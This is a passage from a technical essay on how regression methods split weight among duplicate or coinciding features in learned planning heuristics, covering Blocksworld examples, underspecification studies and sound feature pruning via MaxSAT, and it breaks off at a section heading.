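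Duplicate formulas also affect how the weight divides between features with different meanings. Suppose a feature generator produces three formulas equivalent to *f*, the number of blocks resting on another block, and one for *g*, the number of blocks above A. All four columns are identical on the training states, so the minimum-norm solution gives each formula a weight of 0.25. The three versions of *f* therefore get 0.75 in total, and *g* gets 0.25. This split depends on how many formulas the generator produced for each feature, which is not evidence about which feature is correct.

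### Lasso leaves the division open

Lasso replaces the sum of squared weights in the ridge penalty with the sum of their absolute values. Its purpose is to set many weights to exactly zero and so produce a model with few features. In the blocks example, it minimises

14(1 − w_f − w_g)² + λ(|w_f| + |w_g|)

If neither weight is negative, the penalty is λW, so the expression depends only on the sum W. With λ = 1, the best sum is 27/28, or about 0.964. Every split of this sum into two nonnegative weights is equally good, including (0.964, 0), (0, 0.964) and (0.482, 0.482). Weights with opposite signs can't be optimal, because replacing each with their average would keep the sum and lower the penalty.

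The solution a user gets depends on the program. Many programs use coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from zero with *f* first, it sets w_f to 27/28. A small increase in w_g would now reduce the squared error by exactly as much as it adds to the penalty, so w_g stays at zero. If *g* comes first, it gets all the weight instead. A program that starts from zero and updates both weights at once gives them 0.482 each.

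With more features, the outcome can fall between these extremes. In the lasso version of Kremers's simulation, the first feature had a weight of 0.870 before it was duplicated. With the copy added, the original had 0.819 and the copy 0.051, again a total of 0.870. The copy was last in the list, so the program had adjusted 14 other weights before reaching it, which probably left a small amount for the copy. The other weights and the predictions hardly changed. Duplicates thus make lasso's individual weights unreliable without changing its training predictions, whereas in ridge regression they change the predictions too.

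Tibshirani proves that this pattern is general. For a given penalty, a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All of its solutions make the same training predictions, and for any positive penalty they also have the same sum of absolute weights. No feature has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another, but a feature can have a nonzero weight in one and zero in another. In an example with 5 observations and 10 features, two algorithms gave the fourth feature weights of 0.497 and 0, so whether an analyst kept the feature would have depended on which algorithm they ran.

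When the feature values come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one. Multiple solutions arise mainly when features take discrete values, such as the counts and true-or-false conditions usually used in planning. Tibshirani also gives a way to compute each feature's lowest and highest weight across all solutions. For both *f* and *g* this range runs from 0 to 0.964, so neither is needed in every solution.

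In *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, Chen (2025) compared lasso with five other ways of fitting weights to the same kind of features that Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux used. Each method was tried under many settings, with one minute of search per test problem. The best lasso models solved 351 of 900 problems, compared with 427 for Gaussian process regression and 431 for support vector regression. In Spanner, the best results were 36 problems for lasso and 63 for each of the other two, while in Ferry all three solved 65. The comparison doesn't isolate duplicate features, so it can't show whether lasso did worse because of how it divides weight between them.

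### Decision trees and ties

A decision tree has no weights. It repeatedly divides the training states with a test on one feature, such as "is *f* at most 1.5?", and makes a prediction for each final group. To choose a test, the program scores every available feature and threshold by how much the test would reduce the error. Identical columns divide the states the same way at every threshold, so their scores always tie.

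Many programs keep the first of several equally good tests. Under this rule, a tree that scores *f* before *g* never uses *g*, because the two columns are still identical within each smaller group and *f* wins every tie. Other programs shuffle the features before scoring them, so the choice depends on the random seed. In a random forest, which averages many trees, the program chooses each test from a random selection of the features. Some trees then use *f* and others use *g*, and a large forest uses the two features about equally often.

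### When the columns are nearly identical

Two features may differ on a few training states, so it matters whether their weights stay close when the columns no longer match exactly. Zou and Hastie proved a bound on the gap for the elastic net, a method that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. Its basic version minimises

squared error + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights) + λ₁ · (sum of absolute weights)

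The result assumes that the targets have been shifted to average zero, and that each column has an average of zero and squares that add up to 1. Let ρ be the correlation between columns *i* and *j*, and let ‖y‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared targets. If the two fitted weights are nonzero and have the same sign, then

|w_i − w_j| ≤ (‖y‖/λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ))

The proof takes three steps:

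1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each nonzero weight is zero. Subtracting the equation for w_j from the one for w_i cancels the lasso terms, because the signs are the same. What remains is w_i − w_j = (1/λ₂) · (x_i − x_j)·r, where x_i and x_j are the columns, r is the list of errors and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
2. Such a product is never larger than the length of one list times the length of the other. The length of x_i − x_j is √(2(1 − ρ)).
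3. The length of r is at most ‖y‖. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would give a lower total than the supposed minimum.

The printed theorem states its bound using the sum of the targets' absolute values, but its proof uses ‖y‖. The printed bound is true but weaker. Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010) restate it with ‖y‖ in *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*.

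When ρ = 1, the bound is zero, so the weights are equal, as in the exact case. With λ₂ = 1, the weights differ by at most 0.14‖y‖ at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.014‖y‖ at 0.9999. For comparison, each weight is about 0.33‖y‖ if two nearly identical columns fit the targets perfectly and λ₁ is zero. With λ₂ = 0.01, the bound at a correlation of 0.99 is 14‖y‖, far larger than the weights, so the theorem is not useful when the ridge part of the penalty is weak. Zou and Hastie's final version of the elastic net multiplies all the weights, and therefore the bound, by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage.

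Lasso alone has no such guarantee. Kempe and Rosenberg describe a simulation with six features, three of them noisy measurements of one hidden quantity and three of another, with correlations of about 0.97 within each group. Lasso divided the weight within the groups almost arbitrarily, and small changes in the data can shift that division drastically. Kempe and Rosenberg argue for spreading the weight evenly among such features because independent measurement errors partly cancel. The average of three equally noisy measurements has a third of the error variance of one. This argument doesn't apply to *f* and *g*, which are exact counts of different things and have no measurement errors to cancel.

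Zou and Hastie wanted to keep whole groups of related features because they had in mind genes that act together. A biologist may want the full list of genes in a group, even if a few would predict just as well. In a study of leukaemia with 38 training samples, Zou and Hastie's method selected 45 genes, where lasso could have selected at most 38, and it misclassified none of 34 test samples.

### Scaled, complementary and summed columns

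Equal weights depend on the columns having identical values, not just the same information. Suppose a model uses *f* together with the load on A in kilograms, which is twice *f* on every training state. Any weights with w_f + 2w_load = 1 fit perfectly, and the minimum-norm solution is w_f = 0.2 and w_load = 0.4. Kempe and Rosenberg show that ridge regression makes the weights proportional to the scales of the columns. The load has twice the scale of *f*, so it gets twice the weight and contributes four times as much to the prediction, 80 per cent against 20.

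The choice of units can therefore decide which feature the model relies on. If the load were measured in grams, it would account for almost the entire prediction. Lasso uses only the column with the larger scale, which is the load even in kilograms, because a weight of 0.5 on the load gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on *f*. Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives the minimum-norm weights, but Adam does not, because it divides out the size of each weight's gradients. Under Adam, both weights take practically equal steps from zero and end near 1/3 each, so the load contributes two thirds of the prediction.

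Standardising features before ridge regression avoids this dependence on units. *Linear Model and Extensions* describes this convention, which usually involves subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The columns for *f* and the load then become identical, so they get equal weights. In the original units, with a negligible penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and each feature accounts for half of any change in the prediction.

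One complementary pair is *g* and the number of blocks on the table, *c*, which equals 6 − *g* on the training states. The two columns are linearly dependent only if the model also has a constant term. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that ridge regression usually excludes the constant term from the penalty. As the penalty approaches zero, the weights approach 0.5 for *g* and −0.5 for *c*, with a constant of 3. The model treats the two features equally, but their weights have opposite signs because the columns move in opposite directions.

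If the penalty includes the constant, the minimum-norm solution changes to 0.974 for *g*, −0.026 for *c* and 0.158 for the constant. Using *c* requires a large constant to offset it, and that constant now adds to the penalty. Gradient descent from zero also arrives at this solution if the constant is trained like any other weight. How the code treats the constant, which seems unrelated to either feature, therefore determines whether the model relies on both equally or almost entirely on *g*.

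The weights follow a different pattern when one feature equals the sum of two others on the training set. Suppose *d* counts the blocks directly on A, *u* counts those higher up in its tower, and *f* = *d* + *u* on the training states. Without a constant term, the minimum-norm weights are 2/3 for *f* and 1/3 each for *d* and *u*. Lasso with a small penalty keeps only *f*, because one weight of about 1 incurs a smaller penalty than two. The correct value in this problem is always *d* + *u*, so lasso drops the two features that together give the right answer in every state and keeps the one that matches it only on the training set.

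## What goes wrong on a state where the features differ?

When a model gives two features equal weights because they agreed throughout training, its error on a new state depends on how much the features differ there and how much their correct weights differ. The error can be large enough that the model rates a state that already meets the goal below one that does not. If the training source only produces states where the features agree, no test on states from that source will detect the problem.

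### The size of the error

Assume that the correct value really is a weighted sum of the two features:

true value = a · f(s) + b · g(s)

On the training states *f* and *g* are equal, so the data determine only a + b. A method that divides this sum evenly gives each feature the weight (a + b)/2. Subtracting the true value from the prediction leaves

error = (a + b)/2 · (f + g) − a · f − b · g = **(b − a)/2 · (f − g)**

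A positive error is an overestimate. The same subtraction works for any other division of the sum. If the learned weight on *f* is *u*, and *g* gets the remainder, a + b − *u*, then

error = (u − a) · (f − g)

Both formulas assume that training found the correct sum. A ridge penalty makes the sum slightly too small, which adds a small error.

### The blocks example

When the goal is to clear block A, the true cost is *g*, the number of blocks above A. The correct weights are therefore b = 1 for *g* and a = 0 for *f*, the number of blocks resting on another block. An even split (a = b = 1/2) overestimates the cost by (f − g)/2, and keeping only *f* doubles the error to f − g.

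| State | f | g | True cost | Even split | Only f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block on A, four alone (a training state) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A clear, the other five in one tower | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One block on A, the other four in one tower | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| All six in one tower, two of them above A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

These states are common. Over all 4,051 arrangements of six blocks, the true cost averages 1.29 moves, and the even split overestimates it by 1.21 on average. In 1,546 of the arrangements, A is already clear, so the goal is met and the true cost is 0. The even split predicts 0 for only one of these, the arrangement with every block on the table.

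The same three training states, with the same costs of 1, 2 and 3, would also arise if the goal were to put every block on the table, so they give the learner no reason to keep only *g*. For that goal the true cost is always *f*. The even split would then be wrong by the same amount in the other direction, predicting 2 moves for the tower of five when four are needed.

A learner that keeps one feature is right for one of these goals and wrong by *f* − *g* for the other. The even split is wrong by half as much for both. If the two goals were equally likely, the two approaches would have the same average absolute error, but the even split would have half the average squared error. That advantage depends on the split being even. If duplicate formulas raise the weight on *f* to 0.75, as in the earlier example, the prediction for the tower of five rises to 3.

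### When the wrong state looks better

The even split ranks the states in the first two rows of the table in the wrong order. It predicts 1 for the training state, which is one move from the goal, and 2 for the state with A clear, which already satisfies the goal. The difference between two states' predictions equals the difference between their true costs plus (b − a)/2 times the difference between their values of f − g. Here the state with A clear has a true cost 1 lower, but its f − g is 4 higher, which adds 2 to its prediction and makes that prediction 1 higher than the training state's.

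The order of the predictions matters because many planners use greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest predicted cost. As *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) describes, the search keeps a queue of states generated but not yet expanded. It removes the state with the lowest prediction, checks whether that state meets the goal, and if not adds its successors to the queue. A goal state with too high a prediction can therefore stay in the queue while the search expands other states. Doubling every prediction would not change the search, because the order would stay the same. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* similarly argues that how well a heuristic orders states is a better guide to a greedy planner's performance than its mean squared error.

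In the blocks problem as described so far, the even split never misleads this search. Moving a block from above A to the table lowers both features, so the prediction falls by 1. No other move lowers it by more than 0.5. So the search clears A in the fewest possible moves, and the two states in the reversal are never in the queue together.

Keeping only *f* is riskier. Moving a block from any tower to the table lowers *f* by 1, so useless moves tie with useful ones. For example, the state with one block on A and the other four in a separate tower needs only one move, but depending on how the search breaks ties, it may dismantle the separate tower first and return a four-move plan.

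The even split also fails once a single action can remove a lot of irrelevant stacking. Add an action that spreads a whole tower across the table in one step, allowed only if A is not in that tower. The cost of clearing A is still *g* in every state. From the same starting state, the search now generates these successors, among others:

- The block on A goes to the table. The goal is met, and the prediction is 1.5.
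- The block on A goes onto the other tower. The goal is met, and the prediction is 2.
- The other tower is spread across the table. One block is still on A, and the prediction is 1.

The search expands the third state first and returns a plan of two moves where one would do. With ten such towers, it would spread all ten before moving the block on A, and return a plan of 11 moves.

Chrestien and colleagues point out that a heuristic can be exact on every state of the training plans and still make the search arbitrarily inefficient, if it predicts lower values for states off those plans than for any state on them. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates this with a heuristic that has zero training error on an optimal plan but gives wrong values to neighbouring states, so greedy search does not go straight to the goal. In practice too, Chen found no strong correlation between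 training performance and planning performance in more than a million planning runs with learned heuristics.

### Why an ordinary test gives a perfect score

The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test, which uses examples set aside from the same source before training. If the coincidence is structural, f − g is zero on all of them, and so is the error. In the blocks example, any two weights that add up to 1 get a perfect score. Cross-validation has the same limit, and Zuin and Veloso (2025) note in *A 6 or a 9?* that its guarantees no longer apply when the data come from a different distribution.

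If the features coincide in the training set only by chance, the test set may include a state where they differ, but the average error can still be too small to reveal the problem. For example, if the features differ by 4 on 1 per cent of states and agree on the rest, the even split is wrong by 2 moves on those states, but its average error over all states is only 0.02 moves.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. Each positive training example is a single ring with two marked nodes exactly opposite each other. Each negative example is two separate rings with one marked node in each. The rules "the marked nodes are connected" and "the marked nodes are opposite each other on one ring" both classify every example correctly. Testing on more graphs of these two kinds could not distinguish the rules,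 but testing on a ring with the marked nodes side by side would, because those nodes are connected but not opposite.

Models trained from different random initial weights can also make the same predictions in testing but different ones on a state where the features differ. Gradient descent preserves the initial difference between the two weights, so one run can end at (0.7, 0.3) and another at (0.3, 0.7). For the state with A clear and a tower of five, the first model predicts 2.8 and the second predicts 1.2.

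However, agreement between retrained models is only weak evidence that their predictions are right. If the starting weights are drawn independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, predictions for that state have a standard deviation of only about 0.28 around an average of 2, and almost all of them are wrong by roughly 2. If every run starts from zero, the predictions are identical.

### Underspecification

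D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "underspecification" for the wider problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which model it returns.

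They distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. One example of such a case is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining should reproduce that fault each time, whereas the fault can vary between runs when a procedure is underspecified.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples, a standard model of an epidemic, has the same algebra as the blocks. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. Early case numbers depend almost entirely on the growth rate, β − 1/D, so they can't determine β and D separately. For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. In the first case, about 0.4 per cent of the population is infected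 at the peak, and in the second about 30 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that their columns in a dataset are nearly identical, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters. The models did about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British training population. Their accuracy varied much more on people from outside that population, and their ranking on the British data correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on the new data.

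To detect such differences in neural networks, they used *stress tests*, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe a particular aspect of its behaviour. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its scores on the stress tests.

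Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either satisfied two rules or broke both. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires proper nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. Every stress-test string was a separating case, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting.

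Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them, as the nesting rule requires. Some networks that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training data, differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of strings they accepted.

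Another 18 networks accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. That rule fails on many of the training strings, so these networks must have used something else on those strings. So we can't always predict what a neural network will do on a separating case, even if we know every rule that fits the training data. The linear model is simpler because its weights are the same on every state.

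Equally accurate models can also disagree on ordinary test data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks and compared those whose accuracy was within a few points of the best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, as many as half of the test images received different labels from at least two of the networks. The figure is high partly because it counts disagreements between any two networks in the group. A single pair with 86 per cent accuracy, about the average here, can disagree on at most 28 per cent of images. Features that coincided exactly on the test images would cause no disagreement there, so these networks must differ in other ways too.

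Forecasts far beyond the data are especially likely to go wrong. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied scaling laws, formulas that AI developers use to predict how a model's error will fall as they train it with more computing power. On a synthetic data set, they found two versions of the formula whose fitting errors were both within 1 per cent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, the two versions' predictions of the computing needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 74.6.

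### When the coincidence does no harm

The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. One factor is zero if *f* and *g* are equal on every state that the model has to evaluate. This is guaranteed for truly equivalent features, such as the four in the Blocksworld model of Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux. Other features would have to be equal on every state that the search evaluates, including those it rejects.

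That condition is hard to meet, because a search can reach a separating state in its first step, even on a problem from the training set. For example, a search from the training state with three blocks on A and two alone also evaluates moving the top block onto one of the single blocks. This move gives *f* = 3 and *g* = 2, and the even split predicts 2.5 for the resulting state instead of 2.

If the correct weights are instead equal, a method that splits the weight evenly makes no error, but one that keeps a single feature can. Suppose a robot has to collect every key and every coin in a building, and each takes one action. The number of actions is the number of keys plus the number of coins, so both correct weights are 1. If every training problem has as many keys as coins, the weights only have to add up to 2 to fit the training set. An even split gives each feature a weight of 1, which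 is correct for any mixture of keys and coins. A learner that keeps only the keys gives them a weight of 2, so for three keys and one coin it predicts 6 actions instead of 4.

A greedy search is also unaffected by an error that is the same for every state it compares. If five of the blocks were glued together in a tower away from A, they would add 2 to every prediction in that problem and leave the order of the states unchanged. The predictions would still be wrong, which would matter if someone used them to decide which of two problems is quicker to solve.

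## What happens when planners delete features that look redundant?

Programs that generate features automatically produce many that have the same values on every training state, and some planners delete the duplicates before training. The learner loses no information about the training states, because one copy of each feature remains. But if the duplicates differ on other states, the one that was kept now carries all the weight, whether or not it was the right one. Hao, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux found that careful deletion slightly raised the number of problems solved, while cruder methods usually lowered it. They judge whether a deletion is safe by how the features are computed, without checking whether they agree on new states.

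### From a state to a list of counts

The features in these experiments come from the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart. Chen and colleagues adapted it to planning in four steps:

1. **Build a graph.** Every object, every fact that is true in the state and every goal fact becomes a node. An edge joins each fact to the objects it mentions, and a label on the edge records the object's position in the fact.
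2. **Colour the nodes.** All objects start with the same colour. A fact's colour shows its type and whether it is a goal already met, a goal not yet met, or a true fact that is not a goal. A domain with *p* types of fact therefore has at most 1 + 3*p* starting colours.
3. **Recolour.** In each round, a node's old colour and the colours and edge labels of its neighbours determine its new colour. Two nodes get the same new colour only if all of these match.
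4. **Count.** After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts how many nodes received each colour. Each colour seen in training is a feature, and its count is the feature's value.

A learner then fits one weight per colour, and the heuristic is the weighted sum of the counts. The heuristic ignores any colour that first appears after training.

Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B and B on the table, and the state already meets it. Leaving out the facts about which blocks are clear, the graph has four nodes:

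| Node | Starting colour | Colour after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | Block | Upper block of a met stacking goal |
| Block B | Block | Lower block of a met stacking goal, also in a met table goal |
| "A is on B" | Met stacking goal | Met stacking goal linked to two blocks |
| "B is on the table" | Met table goal | Met table goal linked to one block |

The count is 2 for "block" and 1 for each of the other six colours.

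Real problems produce far more colours. With four rounds, Chen and colleagues got between 108 features (in Miconic, a domain about lifts) and 23,202 (in Rovers) from the competition's training problems. Their best learned heuristic solved 502 of the 900 test problems, while h^FF, a widely used heuristic that involves no learning, solved 430.

### Where the duplicates come from

The procedure itself creates some duplicates. A fact that a block is on the table always involves exactly one block, so every met table goal gets the same new colour in the first round. The old and new colours therefore have equal counts in every possible state. In the second round, the colour of "B is on the table" incorporates the colour B received in the first. Each block with that first-round colour has exactly one such fact, so the block colour and the fact colour also have equal counts in every state. Such repetition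 can account for groups like the four truly equivalent Blocksworld features described earlier.

Other duplicates depend on which states are in the training set. Keep the same goal and train on two of the three arrangements of two blocks:

| State | Met table goals | Met stacking goals | Moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A on B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Not in training:* both on the table | 1 | 0 | 1 |

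In all three states, the number of moves is 2 minus the sum of the two counts. Suppose the learner uses only these counts and a constant. If it divides the weight equally, it gets a constant of 2 and a weight of −1 for each count, and correctly predicts 1 for the unseen state. If it deletes the stacking count first, the table count gets a weight of −2 and the learner predicts 0, as if the goal were already met. If it deletes the table count instead, it predicts 2.

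Deleting a feature can also help. In the earlier problem of clearing block A, deleting *f* (the number of blocks resting on another block) would have left the right heuristic.

### When one feature is an ingredient of another

Every feature in a group with identical columns is redundant by Hao and colleagues' definition, so at least one has to stay. They also say that one feature depends on another if computing the first gives the second without further computation. In the four-node example, B's colour after one round depends on the starting colours "block", "met stacking goal" and "met table goal".

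Deleting a feature saves no computing time if a remaining feature is built from it, because the planner still has to compute the deleted one. Deleting it while the program is still generating features can do more damage, because later features that depend on it may never be generated.

Hao and colleagues trace a greedy method of this kind to Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*. After each round, the method deletes any new feature whose column matches an existing feature's column. If two new features match each other, it keeps one at random.

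Chen and colleagues imagined a training set in which a block lies correctly on the table exactly when it has the correct block above it. B's colour after one round may then have the same count as the starting colour "met table goal", in which case the greedy method deletes B's colour. In the second round, "A is on B" would have received a colour built from the first-round colours of both blocks. The count of that colour is the number of finished towers of exactly two blocks. If the training towers vary in height, there may be no other feature with the same values, but the program can't build this one without B's first-round colour.

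This loss was severe in Hao and colleagues' preliminary experiments. With greedy deletion, the program stopped generating features after two rounds, whereas without deletion it generated additional unique features from the third round on.

They therefore call deleting a feature *sound* if the feature is redundant and no other feature depends on it. A planner can still remove a whole chain of features by starting with those from the last round and working backwards.

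### Why the best sound deletion is hard to find

Choosing which member of a group to keep affects which ingredients have to stay. Hao and colleagues proved that finding the largest sound deletion is NP-complete. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and one that did would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems.

The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is the problem of finding the smallest set that shares at least one element with every given set. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}, the answer is {2, 5}.

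We can turn this into a deletion problem by creating six simple features with identical columns, one for each number. For each set, we also create a group of complex features with identical columns, one for each member. Each complex feature depends on the simple feature with its number. This gives 14 features, and at least one complex feature from each of the four groups has to stay.

The planner can delete eight of the 14 features if it keeps the complex features built on 2 and 5, which require only two simple features. It can delete only six if it keeps those built on 1, 3, 4 and 6, which require four. Finding the most features it can delete is therefore the same as finding the smallest hitting set.

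In practice, Hao and colleagues pass the problem to a MaxSAT solver, a program that must satisfy a list of hard rules and tries to satisfy as many soft rules as possible. Each feature has a variable that is true if the planner deletes it. The rules are:

- **Hard:** keep at least one feature from every group with identical columns.
- **Hard:** if a feature stays, keep everything it depends on.
- **Soft:** delete each feature.

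In the printed formulas, true means "delete" in the soft rules but "keep" in the hard ones, so they need a correction before anyone implements them. The solver took only seconds on the paper's data. The main disadvantage is that the program must generate every feature before it can delete any.

They compared this method with the greedy one and three others that are also unsound. One runs MaxSAT after every round, when the features that later rounds will need are still unknown. Another deletes rare features, those that appear in at most 1 per cent of the training states. The last runs MaxSAT once on the complete set of features and then deletes the rare ones.

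### A sound deletion can still be wrong

In the two-block example, the number of table goals met equals the number of stacking goals met in every training state, and neither feature depends on the other. Deleting either one is sound if no remaining feature needs it, but the prediction for the unseen state is wrong whichever one is deleted. Soundness guarantees that the remaining features can still be computed and that each deleted feature matches another feature on the training states, but not necessarily on other states.

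Hao and colleagues define redundancy for a fixed set of states, but when they discuss pruning, they refer to "semantically equivalent" features and say that redundant features have no effect on expressiveness, the range of functions a model can represent. That is true of features that agree everywhere, but for a spurious equivalence it is true only on the training states. The two-block model can represent the exact number of moves with both counts, but not with only one of them.

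They illustrate redundancy with Chen and colleagues' four equivalent features but omit the accompanying warning about finite training sets. They also do not report how many deletions relied on spurious equivalences. The share of features MaxSAT deleted ranged from 4.8 per cent (Satellite, two rounds) to 95 per cent (Sokoban, four rounds). These figures measure redundancy on the training states, so they may include both true and spurious equivalences.

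Bonet and colleagues make this distinction explicit, though they use "sound" in a different sense. They plan with abstract actions, which describe only how an action changes the features. An abstract action is sound if, wherever its conditions hold, some real action has the described effect. They define soundness over all reachable states and also over a sample, but only the first definition guarantees a correct plan. They add that the two definitions converge when the sample is large enough, but a structural coincidence remains in a sample of any size.

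The competition's Childsnack domain has a gap of this sort. Its training problems have at most one child who is allergic to gluten, while its test problems can have any number (Chen 2024, *WLPlan*). Any two features that differ only when several children are allergic must therefore have identical columns, and sound pruning may delete the one that matters. In Hao and colleagues' results for this domain, however, sound pruning never lowered the number of problems solved. The features it merged may have been truly equivalent, or their differences may not have affected the search.

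### Training data from the search tree

Hao and colleagues trained their models to rank states rather than predict the cost to the goal. Earlier methods took the rankings from an optimal plan and its immediate alternatives. Each state on the plan ranks above the state before it and at least as high as the other states the planner could have reached in that step.

The planner that finds an optimal plan usually examines many more states. It uses A* search, which expands the state with the lowest value of

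f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the cost of reaching the state and h(s) estimates the remaining cost. The heuristic has to be *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates. Hao and colleagues obtain extra rankings from the finished search in two ways:

- **From the estimate.** Suppose the true remaining cost from a plan state *p* is 3, and h(s) = 4 for a state *s* off the plan. The true cost from *s* is at least 4, so *p* ranks above *s*.
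- **From the order of expansion.** Suppose A* expanded *s* before *p*, and h(p) is no larger than h(s). Hao and colleagues conclude that *p* ranks at least level with *s*. They reason that f(s) cannot exceed f(p), while the cheapest plan through *s* costs at least as much as the optimal plan. The heuristic must then underestimate the cost from *s* by at least as much as the cost from *p*.

The argument from the order of expansion holds if the heuristic is *consistent*, meaning its estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken. Admissibility alone is not enough, because f can still drop along a path. For example, suppose a plan state *p* is two moves from the start, with h(p) = 0 and a true remaining cost of 5, and the plan state before it has f = 6. A* will expand a state *s* with g = 4 and h = 1 before it reaches *p*, because *s* has f = 5. If the true remaining cost from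 *s* is 4, the rule ranks *p* above *s* although *s* is closer to the goal. The heuristic in these experiments, LM-cut, is admissible but not consistent, so some of the training pairs may be in the wrong order.

In Hao and colleagues' small worked example, the search tree raises the number of stored comparisons from 7 to 12. On the competition problems, with four rounds of recolouring, the number of nonzero entries in the training table rose by 80 per cent in Miconic and by about 60,000 per cent in Floortile.

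Additional states can separate features that coincide on the plan alone, but both states and features take up memory. Hao and colleagues stopped collecting states when the number of states times the number of features reached one billion. Four rounds produce more features than two, so fewer states fit within that limit. With four rounds, the additional states reduced the share of test colours that never appeared in training only from 43 to 39 per cent, a much smaller drop than with two. Deleting features did not make room for more states, because Hao and colleagues deleted them after collecting the states.

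### How many problems each combination solved

The test set had 90 problems in each of ten domains, with a 30-minute limit per problem. Hao and colleagues fitted the weights with either a linear programme (LP), which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, or a support vector machine (SVM). The table shows how many of the 900 problems each combination solved.

| Fit, source of rankings, rounds | No pruning | MaxSAT (sound) | Greedy | MaxSAT every round | Rare features | MaxSAT, then rare features |
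|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, plans, 2 | 479 | 485 | 482 | 473 | 466 | 478 |
| LP, plans, 4 | 482 | 482 | 480 | 483 | 462 | 468 |
| LP, search tree, 2 | 496 | 504 | 484 | 484 | 474 | 462 |
| LP, search tree, 4 | 523 | 531 | 472 | 466 | 460 | 470 |
| SVM, plans, 2 | 465 | 470 | 459 | 466 | 470 | 453 |
| SVM, plans, 4 | 460 | 476 | 462 | 466 | 431 | 461 |
| SVM, search tree, 2 | 472 | 474 | 466 | 458 | 434 | 424 |
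| SVM, search tree, 4 | 461 | 477 | 449 | 458 | 440 | 435 |

Sound pruning raised the total in seven of the eight settings and left it unchanged in the eighth, although the text says it helped in all eight. The average gain was about 8 problems. Greedy pruning and MaxSAT after every round each lost about 10 on average, and the two methods that delete rare features lost 23 to 25.

Pruning did the most damage in the setting that did best without it, LP with search-tree data and four rounds. Greedy pruning cut the number of Spanner problems solved from 70 to 33, and running MaxSAT after every round cut Childsnack from 58 to 13. Sound pruning left Spanner at 70 and raised Childsnack to 59. This fits the argument about ingredients, since the methods that delete features too early did badly where later rounds had the most to add. But greedy pruning also raised Floortile from 10 to 16, so removing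 information sometimes helped.

It is less obvious why sound pruning helps, since every deleted feature duplicates another in training. One possible reason is the effect described earlier, in which extra copies weaken the penalty on a shared column. Removing them can change the fitted weights even when the features have the same values in every state. The SVM's largest gains, 16 problems each, came with four rounds, which produce more duplicates. Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

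Pruning did not help in every domain. With LP, plan data and four rounds, sound pruning lowered the Miconic score from 80 to 71. Spurious equivalences could cause such a loss, but so could a change in the effective penalty or in how the solver chose among equally good weights. Distinguishing these causes would require comparing the deleted features, on the test states, with the features they matched in training.

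Small differences may also be noise. When Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of support vector model five times, the total number of problems solved had a standard deviation of 3.4. The SVM with search-tree data and two rounds gained 2 problems, which is smaller than that.

Coverage is an indirect measure of a heuristic's errors. As Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2025) explain in *Learning for Generalised Planning*, the heuristic only guides a search that returns correct plans and will eventually find one if one exists. A bad deletion therefore lowers coverage only if it makes the search run out of time or memory.

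### A million planning runs

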